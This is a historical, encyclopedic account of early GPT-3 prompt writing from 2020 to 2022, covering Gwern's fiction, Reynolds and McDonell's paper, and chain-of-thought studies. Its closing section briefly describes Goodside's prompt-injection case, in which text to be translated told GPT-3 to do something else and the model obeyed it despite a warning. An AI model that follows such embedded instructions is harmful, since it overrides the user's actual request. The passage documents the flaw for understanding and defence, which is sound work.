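# Prompt programming and the early GPT-3 prompt-writing scene, 2020–2022

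## Gwern's GPT-3 fiction and the idea of prompting as programming (2020)

Prompt programming means getting a language model to do a task by writing text for it to continue, without changing the model itself. The practice took shape in the summer of 2020 around OpenAI's model GPT-3. Over the next two years, a loose group of writers, hobbyists and independent researchers tried prompts on GPT-3 and published the results, mostly on personal websites, forums and Twitter. The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen compiled one of the earliest large collections, a web page called "GPT-3 Creative Fiction", and argued there that writing prompts was a new kind of programming.

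### GPT-3 in mid-2020

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a very large body of text, much of it from the Internet, to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process. A model with only this training, and no further training to follow instructions or chat, is called a base model. It treats a question as the opening of a document to continue. Asked how many eyes a horse has, it might answer, or it might start a knock-knock joke.

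The user supplies a prompt, and the text that the model adds is called the completion. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples of the task, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. The prompt and completion together had to fit into a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of prose, so the model had to continue longer stories without access to their beginnings.

Users could also adjust sampling, the way the software picked tokens. The main control is the temperature, T. If the model gives token i the score z_i, the probability of picking it is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j. At T = 1 the picks follow the model's own probabilities. As T falls, the most likely tokens take a larger share, and at T = 0 the software always picks the top one. Another control, top-p, cuts off the tail of improbable tokens. With "best-of" sampling, the software writes several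 completions independently and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest total probability. Gwern advised setting the temperature high for fiction, perhaps as high as 1, and low for questions with one right answer. Best-of seemed to help with such questions, but it made poems more likely to loop or to repeat a famous original, and Gwern found no setting that produced a new version of "Jabberwocky".

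People could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's beta API, an interface for programmers, or through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model narrates the result. Gwern used the API from June 2020. A news report from that summer, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. A commenter in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, said the GPT-3 version of AI Dungeon cost five dollars; free players got an older model.

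AI Dungeon was a poor way to test what GPT-3 could do. By Gwern's account, its developers had trained the model further on adventure stories, gave it only the last thousand or so tokens, and used the older GPT-2 for the first turn of any custom prompt to block back-door access. Players also could not use best-of sampling. Some of these details date from 2021, and the game kept changing, so they may not all apply to summer 2020.

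### What Gwern made, and why it looked like programming

"GPT-3 Creative Fiction" was circulating by 15 July 2020, when the MetaFilter thread linked to it. Gwern has kept revising it, and it now discusses models released as late as 2026, so any given claim in it may have been added after 2020. The early material includes poems, puns, mock dictionary entries about academic life, Harry Potter parodies in the style of other authors, folk tales told by a "Grandma" chatbot and an attempt at the dialogue Alan Turing imagined between a questioner and a machine. One prompt introduced poetry classics "reimagined and rewritten by an artificial intelligence". GPT-3 wrote the poems and then, without being asked, added reviews of them and commentary on how poetry-writing machines work.

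Gwern's centrepiece was a recreation of "Trurl's Electronic Bard", from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. In Lem's story, the inventor Trurl builds a poetry machine, and his rival Klapaucius challenges it to write six rhymed lines about a haircut with every word beginning with "s". Gwern pasted in the English translation up to the point where the machine answers, and had GPT-3 write the answer. Most early attempts broke the letter rule and told stories about a woman named Sally. Gwern then added other alliterative verse to the prompt, ended it with a single capital S, and got openings such as "Shearsman swift, sure & sculptor". These poems alliterated far more than the early attempts, though several broke down after a few lines.

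With GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor and less than a hundredth of its size, Gwern had needed fine-tuning to get reliable verse, that is, further training on a collection of poems. OpenAI offered no fine-tuning of GPT-3 in June 2020. Gwern found that a description of the task, or a few examples, often did the same work within seconds, and so began to treat the prompt as a program that one writes, tests and debugs. The comparison is loose. A conventional program does the same thing every time, whereas Gwern likened prompting to "coaching a superintelligent cat into learning a new trick", which the cat performs perfectly and then refuses to repeat. (Gwern also remarked that where there is prompt programming there must be "prompt hacking".)

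The literary parodies show what debugging meant in practice. A person would take a request for the plot of *Harry Potter* in the style of Ernest Hemingway as a complete instruction, but GPT-3 only produced a plausible continuation, and on the Internet many kinds of text might follow such a line. Gwern got a dozen profane reviews of twentieth-century literature, or a summary of the plot in Chinese. In other attempts GPT-3 began a parody and then drifted into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface.

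Gwern's solution was to write the first two or three sentences of a parody and let GPT-3 finish it, since the most likely continuation of an unfinished parody is the rest of it. The finished parody then stayed in the context window as an example, which made another title and parody the most likely text to follow, and GPT-3 went on to produce dozens of pairs. Gwern's general rule was to imagine that somebody had already written the desired text and ask how it would begin. The drawback is that the human supplies part of the voice, so some of the prose that readers admire in the results is Gwern's.

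### How much better, and who decided?

Gwern measured progress by how much curation each model needed. Curation means generating several completions and keeping only those a person likes. With the largest GPT-2, Gwern had read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3, about one in five was worth showing, perhaps one in three, "once the prompt is dialed in".

That is weak evidence for a precise ratio, although the direction is probably right. One person judged both models, knew which was which and published no tally. The figure for GPT-3 also leaves out the completions that Gwern discarded while improving the prompt. Good poems were not always entirely original, either. Gwern was struck by the first completion of a poem about ruined monuments, searched for its lines online, and found passages from at least four poems by Byron, Longfellow and Wordsworth mixed in with original ones.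 A judge who did not run that search would have credited GPT-3 with all of it. Gwern did not claim to sample scientifically, and curation remained a normal part of prompt writing, later with tools such as Loom, which displays alternative completions as a tree.

Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, tested prompts with little curation. For *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Sabeti invented a title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. The first version introduced an award-winning story, and the second introduced a story without mentioning awards. The third was written as an amateur sharing their own work, with the words "plz enjoy", and the fourth began "Here is a short story from". Sabeti ran each version at the same settings until it produced five story openings, then published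 all 20. Sabeti left out the other four of the 24 outputs because they were not story openings but things like a summary or a copyright notice.

Sabeti had listed the prompts in the expected order of quality and found that the results matched it. The "award winning" set has pilgrims at an altar and ancient buses hissing up a coast. In the last set, children run home to tell their parents about some bugs, and GPT-3 misspells "underground". This fits Gwern's picture of a model that continues a document at the level of quality it starts with. The word "plz" suggests a careless writer, so the model tends to continue with careless writing. But Sabeti was the only judge, knew which prompt had produced each story and had predicted the outcome. Although the top and bottom of the list clearly differ, five openings per prompt are too few to rank neighbouring prompts.

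### Rhymes, sums and tokens

GPT-3 could parody Hemingway and define a pun, but it could hardly rhyme and might explain a pun wrongly. Gwern attributed these failures to how OpenAI split text into tokens. The method, byte-pair encoding, compresses text by giving common strings of characters their own entries in a list of about 50,000. A common word may be a single entry and a rare one several. The model receives only the entry numbers, so two words that look and sound alike can have unrelated numbers. GPT-3 would therefore have to learn rhymes pair by pair, from the contexts in which the words appear.

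The encoding causes a similar problem with numbers. It might take 70710 as one token or split it at any of several places, which hides the columns that a person uses for adding. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the sum in Turing's imagined dialogue, GPT-3 answered 71492. Gwern put commas in the numbers, lowered the temperature to 0.15, took the best of 20 completions and got the right answer, 105,721. (Turing's machine gives 105621, which is also wrong.) Gwern changed three things at once, so this result doesn't show that the commas were responsible. Matt Brockman, another user, tested thousands of sums of different sizes and found that commas alone improved accuracy several-fold. Commas may also help because they are common in financial writing, where many of the numbers are sums of other numbers.

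Putting spaces between letters had a comparable effect on anagrams, because it forced each letter into its own token. For rhyme, Gwern tried spaced letters, phonetic spelling and notes on pronunciation within the lines, but none of them brought a breakthrough. The tokenisation argument therefore has good support for arithmetic and anagrams, but for rhyme it remained a plausible guess that nobody could test without retraining the model. The haircut poem complicates the argument further, because alliteration also depends on letters, yet it improved a good deal when Gwern added examples to the prompt. Part of that failure had therefore been an ordinary prompting problem.

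Gwern predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently and that larger models would bring only minor gains. The second prediction has held up poorly. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, wrote so many simple rhyming couplets that they became Gwern's main complaint about its verse. Gwern later conceded that scale can partly solve rhyming, since larger models memorise more rhyming pairs. OpenAI's o1-preview could write short poems that followed Klapaucius's "s" rule by retrying until one worked. In a 2026 note, Gwern considers that task solved because Anthropic's Claude Fable, released in the middle of that year, could follow the rule for 235 lines. Following such a rule doesn't make a poem good, though, and Gwern had preferred the original GPT-3 to ChatGPT for its range, even though it rhymed worse.

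### What a failed prompt can prove

Repairs like the comma and the half-written parody led Gwern to a maxim, which a commenter copied into *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* on 18 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A bad completion rules out only the prompt that produced it, because another prompt might still work. Gwern added that nearly every time GPT-3 had seemed to fail, someone had eventually found a better prompt or better settings. Gwern argued that people need good prompts too, and gave the example of surveys in which about 4 per cent of respondents may say that lizard people rule the earth, though no psychologist concludes that they cannot think.

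The maxim was soon tested. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, had published examples of GPT-2's mistakes. A user who tried the same examples on GPT-3 reported in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* that it had handled all of them well so far. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, then looked for harder ones. On 22 August 2020 they published six failures in the MIT Technology Review essay *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice that contains a spoonful of grape juice, and GPT-3 continues the story with "You are now dead." In another, a table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 has the host saw the door in half.

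OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3. They first tried their questions in AI Dungeon, dropped those that the game answered sensibly, and sent the rest to Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access and ran them on GPT-3 itself. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 runs: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers. Gwern took this as a warning against AI Dungeon, since GPT-3 had solved about half of the cases the game had failed.

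The warning is fair, but it doesn't invalidate the six published examples, all of which GPT-3 produced. The counts don't measure GPT-3's overall ability either. Marcus and Davis deliberately chose hard questions, kept no record of those they dropped, and included near-duplicates, and they called the totals "essentially meaningless". Comparing individual runs is more useful. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7 with some other settings changed. In the 0.7 run of the table prompt, the host takes the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Another of the six, in which someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette and GPT-3 drifts into text about the Cremation Association of North America, also had a successful run, at temperature 0. Changing the settings was therefore enough to get a success for at least two of the six. In all four runs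 of the grape juice prompt, the juice was fatal, sickening or at least alarming.

AI Dungeon also affected the wording of the prompts. Many address the reader as "you" because that is the game's preferred style, and second-person text can lead a base model to predict a game or a comic story. Gwern made this point about a variant of another of the six, in which a lawyer with stained trousers considers what else to wear to court. A text that dwells on an absurd alternative is probably setting up a joke, and GPT-3 continued it as one. On that reading, the completion was a reasonable prediction, though it would be poor advice.

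Marcus and Davis anticipated this reply. They showed that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered two options. They objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. This seems right to me as a point about using the model. The example also exposes a weakness in the other half of the maxim, because random guessing between two options would be right half the time, so a single success proves less than Gwern's wording implies.

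If a defender may blame every failure on the prompt, no number of failures can refute the claim that GPT-3 "knows" something. A sceptical commenter in *GPT-3 a disappointing paper* also pointed out that few-shot prompting saves days of preparing training data, but some of that time goes into finding the right prompt. A fairer test would be to fix the prompt beforehand, put many new questions to the model and count the right answers, but neither side did that in 2020.

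In March 2022 Gary Smith, another critic, retried the table and cigarette prompts and got sensible answers, according to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were rewriting answers by hand. OpenAI denied it, Smith conceded the mistake, and the post withdrew the charge. But by then OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further on examples and ratings from people, so the new answers are weak evidence of what the 2020 base model could have done with a better prompt.

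Gwern's best evidence of a GPT-3 failure came from the model's output probabilities. The task, from the forum question *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, was to tell whether a string has an odd or an even number of 1s, so that 1101 gives 1 and 10101001 gives 0. Gwern put spaces between the digits to rule out tokenization problems. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 stayed near 50:50 however many examples Gwern added. This was stronger evidence than a wrong sample, which can occur by chance, because an even split means that the model did not favor the right answer.

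Even this result covers only one format. Gwern suggested that GPT-3 might manage parity by writing out the steps, a trick that AI Dungeon players had already used for arithmetic. Another user objected that GPT-3 could match the parity algorithm almost perfectly. The two findings are compatible because GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Counting along a string in a single step may need more than that, but writing out the steps spreads the counting over many tokens.

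## Reynolds and McDonell's paper on prompt programming (2021)

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tried to make a method out of what Gwern and other GPT-3 users had learned by trial and error. Their short paper appeared at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. It contains a theory of why prompts work, one small experiment and a lot of practical advice.

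Reynolds and McDonell argued that GPT-3 often does not learn a task from the solved examples in a prompt. They thought it had already learned many tasks during training, and that the examples mostly identify which one the user wants. They called this "task location". The theory began as a disagreement with OpenAI, which had reported higher scores when prompts contained more solved examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Its title suggested that GPT-3 learns a task from those examples as it runs.

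Translation is a good example. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach French, so GPT-3 must get nearly all its vocabulary and grammar from training. A clear prompt with no examples should therefore work about as well as one with several.

### The French-to-English test

Reynolds and McDonell checked this on WMT'14, a standard set of French sentences with English translations. They used the BLEU score, which measures how many runs of words a machine translation shares with a human one. Let p_n be the share of the machine's n-word runs that also appear in the human version, for n from 1 to 4. BLEU is 100 × B × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4), where B falls below 1 if the machine's text is too short. An identical translation scores 100, but a good one that uses different words can score far less. Müller and Laurent (2022), in *Cedille*, a paper about a French language model, cite 46.4 as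 the score that dedicated English-to-French systems had reached by 2021.

The experiment used Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models in OpenAI's API. One new prompt, the "simple colon", consisted of "French:", the sentence, and "English:" on a new line. The other, the "master translator", gave a French phrase and ended with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Reynolds and McDonell also reran OpenAI's own prompt.

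| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's published scores* | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| OpenAI's published scores* | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
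| OpenAI's published scores* | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |

*For models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, which Reynolds and McDonell took to be Babbage and Curie.

On Curie, the simple colon prompt with no examples scored 33.3, while the rerun of OpenAI's prompt with ten examples scored 27.9. On Babbage, the simple colon prompt scored 23.5, below the OpenAI prompt's 25.1, although the master translator prompt scored slightly higher than OpenAI's. Adding a single example lowered the simple colon prompt's score on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 continued as if the example and the new sentence belonged to the same story, a fault they called semantic contamination.

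The outputs also showed why OpenAI's zero-shot prompt had scored so badly. Often GPT-3 hadn't attempted a translation, and had instead written another French sentence or a row of underscores, like the blanks on a worksheet. These outputs support task location better than the average scores do, because they distinguish bad translations from cases where GPT-3 never tried to translate. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that without these failures the zero-shot and 64-example scores would be similar, perhaps equal, but they did not count them.

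The comparison with few-shot prompts is much less reliable. OpenAI's published 64-example scores, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any new prompt's, and API limits prevented a rerun with 64 examples. The one-example reruns also scored seven to ten points below OpenAI's figures, so the simple colon prompt may have beaten an unusually low baseline. Reynolds and McDonell suggested that OpenAI had changed the API or used settings they didn't know about.

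They may also have matched the wrong models. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie. EleutherAI, a grassroots research collective, compared the API models' scores on other benchmarks with the published ones and estimated that Babbage and Curie had about 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. If so, Curie should be compared with the published scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Its 33.3 is higher than that model's one-example score of 31.6 but lower than its 64-example score of 36.4.

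Müller and Laurent later ran a nearly identical zero-shot prompt and got 24.56 on Babbage and 27.15 on Curie. Their Curie score is about six points below Reynolds and McDonell's, a bigger gap than the 5.4-point lead behind the claim about few-shot prompts. Differences in settings may explain the gap, but a lead of that size on one language pair is weak evidence. The improvement over OpenAI's zero-shot prompt on Curie is better supported, since even 27.15 is well above 18.7. According to *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023), OpenAI's later instruction-tuned model text-davinci-003 also translated well into English from a zero-shot prompt, and adding examples helped little.

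Some readers took the paper to mean that zero-shot prompts are always better. In a later web guide adapted from the paper's second half, its author firmly rejected that reading. Examples remain useful when a task needs an unusual format or is hard to describe. The guide illustrates this with "Roish", an invented language that adds "ro" to the end of English words. Roish also raises the question of whether a model can pick up a new rule from its prompt, which French could not settle.

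### Do examples locate a task or teach it?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn a task from the examples in a prompt. They gave the examples random labels in tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. A model that learned the task from the examples should have done badly, but across six models, each run in two ways, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores more in several setups, by up to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs, the possible answers and the layout looked like.

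Min and colleagues cited Reynolds and McDonell's idea of task location as consistent with this result. But they rejected the conclusion that examples are unnecessary, and called examples the easiest and least ambiguous way to prompt. Random labels also had some large effects that their averages don't show. On one set of financial sentences, random labels lowered the score of the model GPT-J by nearly 14 points.

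Testing a model with random labels can show that it recognises a task, but not whether it could also learn one. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) added a condition to test learning. They removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, which they reassigned at random for every prompt. The model could then do better than chance only by working out from the examples what each symbol meant.

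The two conditions gave different results across 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat chance by about ten points, but larger models and more examples barely helped. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly and large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did about as well with symbols as with the real labels.

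Reynolds and McDonell were right that examples help a model recognize a task it already learned in training, but this is only part of what examples do. Their experiment suited that part because they tested smaller models on a task that training had already covered, where recognition should account for most of the score. Large models can also use new information in the examples, though Pan and colleagues allowed that this might still be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps a new pattern onto an old concept. Large models can't learn every rule from examples, as Gwern's parity test showed.

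Later work examines how the two abilities interact. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked models through training and found that recognising tasks and learning them compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse performance from examples. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier studies that identify the choice of examples as the most important factor in few-shot prompting. That fits either account, since well-chosen examples could identify a task more precisely or supply more information about it.

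### Leaving no room for the wrong continuation

If the model can already do a task, the prompt has to distinguish that task from the other ways the text could continue. Reynolds and McDonell described several ways to do this. Direct specification names the task ("translate") or implies it through layout, as the simple colon format does. Demonstration uses solved examples. Specification by proxy uses a familiar character or situation to stand for requirements that would take paragraphs to spell out. For instance, a prompt can address a moral question to Gandhi to evoke his outlook.

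Proxies can also be more reliable than literal instructions. Suppose a user wants GPT-3 to explain things simply and point out mistakes. If the prompt asks for this directly, GPT-3 might write a comic dialogue in which one speaker grows increasingly exasperated while repeatedly telling the other they are wrong. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same behaviour, and GPT-3 is less likely to stray from it.

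All these methods depend on constraining how GPT-3 might continue a text. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out that the model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue it, including people with different purposes from the user's. In a companion paper, they treated these possible continuations as a multiverse. A prompt should therefore fit the continuation the user wants and be inconsistent with those the user doesn't want.

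They worked through this with an odd French sentence that begins "Mon corps est un transformateur de soi", roughly "My body is a transformer of the self". The first version puts "Translate French to English:" before it. The most common failure is that the model writes a second French sentence instead of a translation, because the text to translate might be longer. Starting a new line after the sentence makes English more likely, but a French passage can run over several lines. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" makes a second sentence less plausible. Quotation marks show where the sentence ends, though they could also mark dialogue in a longer French passage.

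The simple colon prompt also closes that gap, because French is no longer a reasonable continuation once the prompt ends with "English:". The master translator prompt does the same and adds a hint about quality.

Like Gwern, Reynolds and McDonell called prompt writing "programming", a label writers still argue over. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay on the history of the word "prompt", places prompting uneasily between code and ordinary language.

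### Delaying the answer

GPT-3 can fail a task even when the prompt identifies it clearly. When it has to give the answer in the next token, as in Gwern's parity task, it gets only one pass through the network, which may be too little computation. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this limit partly explained why GPT-3 scored barely above chance on some sections of a large multiple-choice exam, where a person could use scratch paper.

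Other GPT-3 users had already worked around the problem. In 2020, the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted AI Dungeon dialogues in which GPT-3 broke maths problems into steps and checked candidate answers one at a time. Zachary Robertson wrote that year about using a similar guided dialogue to improve GPT-3's maths. In both, a person steered the model throughout, which would be impractical for a test with thousands of questions.

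Reynolds and McDonell proposed replacing the person who writes the prompt with a metaprompt, a general phrase that leads the model to write its own instructions for a specific problem. Their examples include "This problem asks us to" and "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The natural continuation of such a phrase is an explanation, so the answer comes later. They considered this delay essential because once the model has given an answer, whatever it writes next tends to justify it.

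A program that scores the test still has to find the answer, and it can't predict when the reasoning will end. Reynolds and McDonell solved this by inserting the words "Thus, the correct answer is", which GPT-3 then completed with an answer. To choose where to insert the phrase, they had GPT-3 calculate the probability that it would come next after each new token, given the question and everything written so far. They picked the point where that probability peaked.

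The paper's maths example reaches the wrong answer. The question defines f(x) = x*x and asks for f(f(3)). After the "splitting it into steps" metaprompt, GPT-3 wrote that f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27, then added that f(3) = 9, "so f(f(3)) = 27". The right answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 9*9. GPT-3 gave its answer before working out f(3), and didn't change it afterwards. The metaprompt was meant to prevent this, yet the paper prints the example without comment. The web guide's author had accepted a similar derivation of 27, and months passed before a reader noticed.

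The paper's other example for this metaprompt, an SAT analogy question, shows only a sensible four-step plan. The web guide includes a longer completion with the same plan, in which GPT-3 then eliminates the correct pair and chooses a wrong one. These examples show that a metaprompt could make GPT-3 write out steps, but they provide no evidence that the steps improved its answers.

That evidence came from Wei, Wang and colleagues' *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which put worked solutions into few-shot prompts instead of bare answers. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with bare answers.

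Two of their control experiments are directly relevant to Reynolds and McDonell's explanation. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra passes through the network but no useful text to read back. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as ordinary few-shot prompts. The first result suggests that extra computation is not enough by itself and that the written steps matter, as the comparison with scratch paper implies. The second supports the warning about early verdicts.

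In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested phrases much like the 2021 metaprompts on text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, the model got 17.7 per cent right without any such phrase and 72.2 per cent with Reynolds and McDonell's wording, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". The best phrase, "Let's think step by step", scored 78.7 per cent, while "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8. To collect the answer, they let the model finish its reasoning and then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", a simpler version of the 2021 insertion.

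Kojima and colleagues credited the earlier wording but described it as a task-specific example that Reynolds and McDonell had not measured. They were right about the measurement, but "task-specific" seems unfair, since Reynolds and McDonell had used the same sentence on algebra and on a verbal analogy, and had called it generic. Step-by-step prompting also improved results from the largest of the original GPT-3 models, so the effect did not depend on instruction tuning.

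The same experiments weaken the case against examples. Eight ordinary examples raised the MultiArith score only to 33.8 per cent, but eight examples with written-out steps raised it to 93.0, well above the score with any zero-shot phrase. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, "Let's think step by step" lowered the score from 68.8 to 64.6.

### Do these phrases still help?

The benefit became less reliable with newer models. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports no overall gain from chain-of-thought prompts on abstract puzzles with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 improved on two datasets. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes did not follow the instruction "Let's think step by step" or gave its score before its reasons. A stricter instruction made it reason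 first, but its scores then matched people's judgments less well than without such a prompt.

We can't infer much from either result about the leading models of 2026. Developers now train many models to work through a problem before answering, so the phrase probably helps them less. The idea behind the phrase has held up better than its wording, since these models still benefit from writing out steps first.

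Prompt wording in general can still matter, though its effects are hard to predict. In the Wharton report *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to a prompt could produce dramatically different results from the same model, as could changes to the scoring method. This is a problem for anyone who recommends a phrase because it produced a few good outputs, as most prompt writers did in 2020 and 2021.

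Expert personas, prompts that begin with a line such as "You are an expert", descend from the proxy method. Reynolds and McDonell's elaborate version, the "Expert Generator", is a story in which a machine finds the best person to answer a question. For a question about how to align artificial general intelligence, the machine chooses Elon Musk. In the web guide, it picks John von Neumann for the f(f(3)) problem, but he only stares silently at the questioner. Even the master translator prompt had mixed results in the 2021 table. It scored three points higher than the plain colon prompt on Babbage and slightly lower on Curie.

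Researchers have since found that personas improve a model's tone and safety but can make its factual answers less accurate, according to an article summarising their work in the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Both effects were largest in the models with the most training to follow instructions. The article recommends personas for writing and formatting, and neutral prompts for fact-checking and statistics.

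## Riley Goodside's GPT-3 screenshots (2022)

By 2022 OpenAI offered text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further to follow instructions. This training, called instruction tuning, often uses human ratings. Riley Goodside, a data scientist who had spent most of his career at dating companies, tested the model for much of that year and posted screenshots of the results on Twitter. The screenshots led to a job for him, and one set made a serious security flaw public.

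### What instruction tuning changed

A tuned model still writes one token at a time, but tuning changes the probabilities so that the most likely text after a request is an attempt to fulfil it. Gwern had to write the opening of a parody to get GPT-3 to finish it, whereas a user of text-davinci-002 could often just ask for one. *GPT-3*, a user guide on Henrik Karlsson's website, recommended this model because it let people be "a bit sloppier" with their prompts.

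Prompting GPT-3 still took some care. In the September 2024 Interconnects podcast *Interviewing Riley Goodside on the science of prompting*, Goodside recalled that users had to adjust penalties to stop the model repeating itself and avoid ending a prompt with a space. GPT-3's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a space at the end of the prompt produced a sequence that was rare in its training data.

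GPT-3 also tended to answer questions that had no answer. In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published several examples in The Economist, including a question about when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. As Goodside remembered it, someone at OpenAI fixed nearly all of these failures by telling GPT-3 how to reply to a silly question. This fits Gwern's point that the prompt may be at fault when GPT-3 fails, but whoever wrote the fix had already seen the questions.

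Tuning had a cost too. Goodside told Semafor in July 2023 that something "has been lost". Older models never refused a request, and would invent an absurd etymology for a made-up word. Asked who it was, one might claim to be a student in Ohio. (The writer janus made a similar complaint, that tuning had narrowed GPT-3's output.)

### What the screenshots showed

Goodside earned a computer science degree in 2009 and joined the dating site OkCupid in 2011, according to The Washington Post's *Have you heard of an AI whisperer* (2023). By the end of 2021 he was working at Grindr, a gay dating app, which he then left to study language models. TWIML's profile *Riley Goodside* also lists a job as a data scientist at CopyAI, which sells AI writing software.

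AI Dungeon gave Goodside an early introduction to language models, but Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, convinced him that they could do more than imitate styles. There was little advice online about prompting them beyond a few viral screenshots of funny completions, so he began posting his own. He later said in *From Poetry to Programming*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the posts were partly "a campaign to break into the AI industry and get me hired".

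In an early experiment, Goodside tested how long a set of instructions could get before GPT-3 stopped following it. OpenAI had trained the model on short requests, such as a translation or ten ideas for an ice cream shop. Goodside found that it could often follow a full page of steps, though it sometimes made mistakes. When he asked a member of OpenAI's technical staff whether they had expected this, they said they had not, and that the model had generalised from many shorter training examples.

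In August 2022 Goodside posted a way to control the format of GPT-3's output. The prompt contained a partly written computer program, with the missing parts described in English between special markers. GPT-3 replaced each description with code and kept the rest. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) recommended the pattern for generating complex code and complete web pages. One prompt was for code to find the lowest palindromic Fibonacci number above a given number, and another was for a game of tic-tac-toe. The tic-tac-toe prompt needed an explicit instruction to implement every function completely, because GPT-3 otherwise took shortcuts in long programs.

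The template works because a half-finished program leaves few plausible ways to continue, which is the reason Reynolds and McDonell had given. In the thread, Goodside (2022) described the theme as "I know exactly what I want, but I forget the import names", and he advised trusting the model only with idioms and syntax. He did not present the template as proof that GPT-3 could design software.

Goodside said that the first example was a single completion at temperature 0, with no cherry-picking. That makes it better evidence than Gwern's selected poems, because rerunning a prompt at temperature 0 gives nearly the same completion each time, which leaves little to select from. He also linked to some of the prompts on OpenAI's website, where other people could rerun them. But he chose which tasks to post, and nobody knows how many prompts failed first.

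The best-known prompt, from October 2022, begins "You are GPT-3" and lists the model's faults, including its inability to do maths and its "annoying tendency to just make up highly specific, but wrong, answers". It then introduces IPython, a program that runs Python code one command at a time, as an aid. When given a sum, GPT-3 wrote a command, and a person ran it in IPython and pasted the real result back into the prompt.

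The prompt depended on a stop sequence, a string of characters at which the API ends the completion. IPython labels each result with "Out[", and Willison pointed out that stopping there kept GPT-3 from inventing the result. Even a tuned model was still completing a document, and a transcript of an IPython session has a result after every command, so GPT-3 would naturally have made one up. The prompt also offered a practical way around the arithmetic problem that Gwern had tried to fix with commas, because GPT-3 could write code for sums that it got wrong on its own. The Cognitive Revolution's introduction calls this kind of loop a precursor of AI agents, in which software now does the copying and pasting.

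### The translation prompt that changed jobs

In September 2022 Goodside posted a prompt with instructions for GPT-3 to translate some English text into French. The text was an instruction to do something else, and GPT-3 followed it instead. Adding a warning that the text might contain deceptive directions didn't help. Gwern had expected this kind of "prompt hacking" to come with prompt programming.

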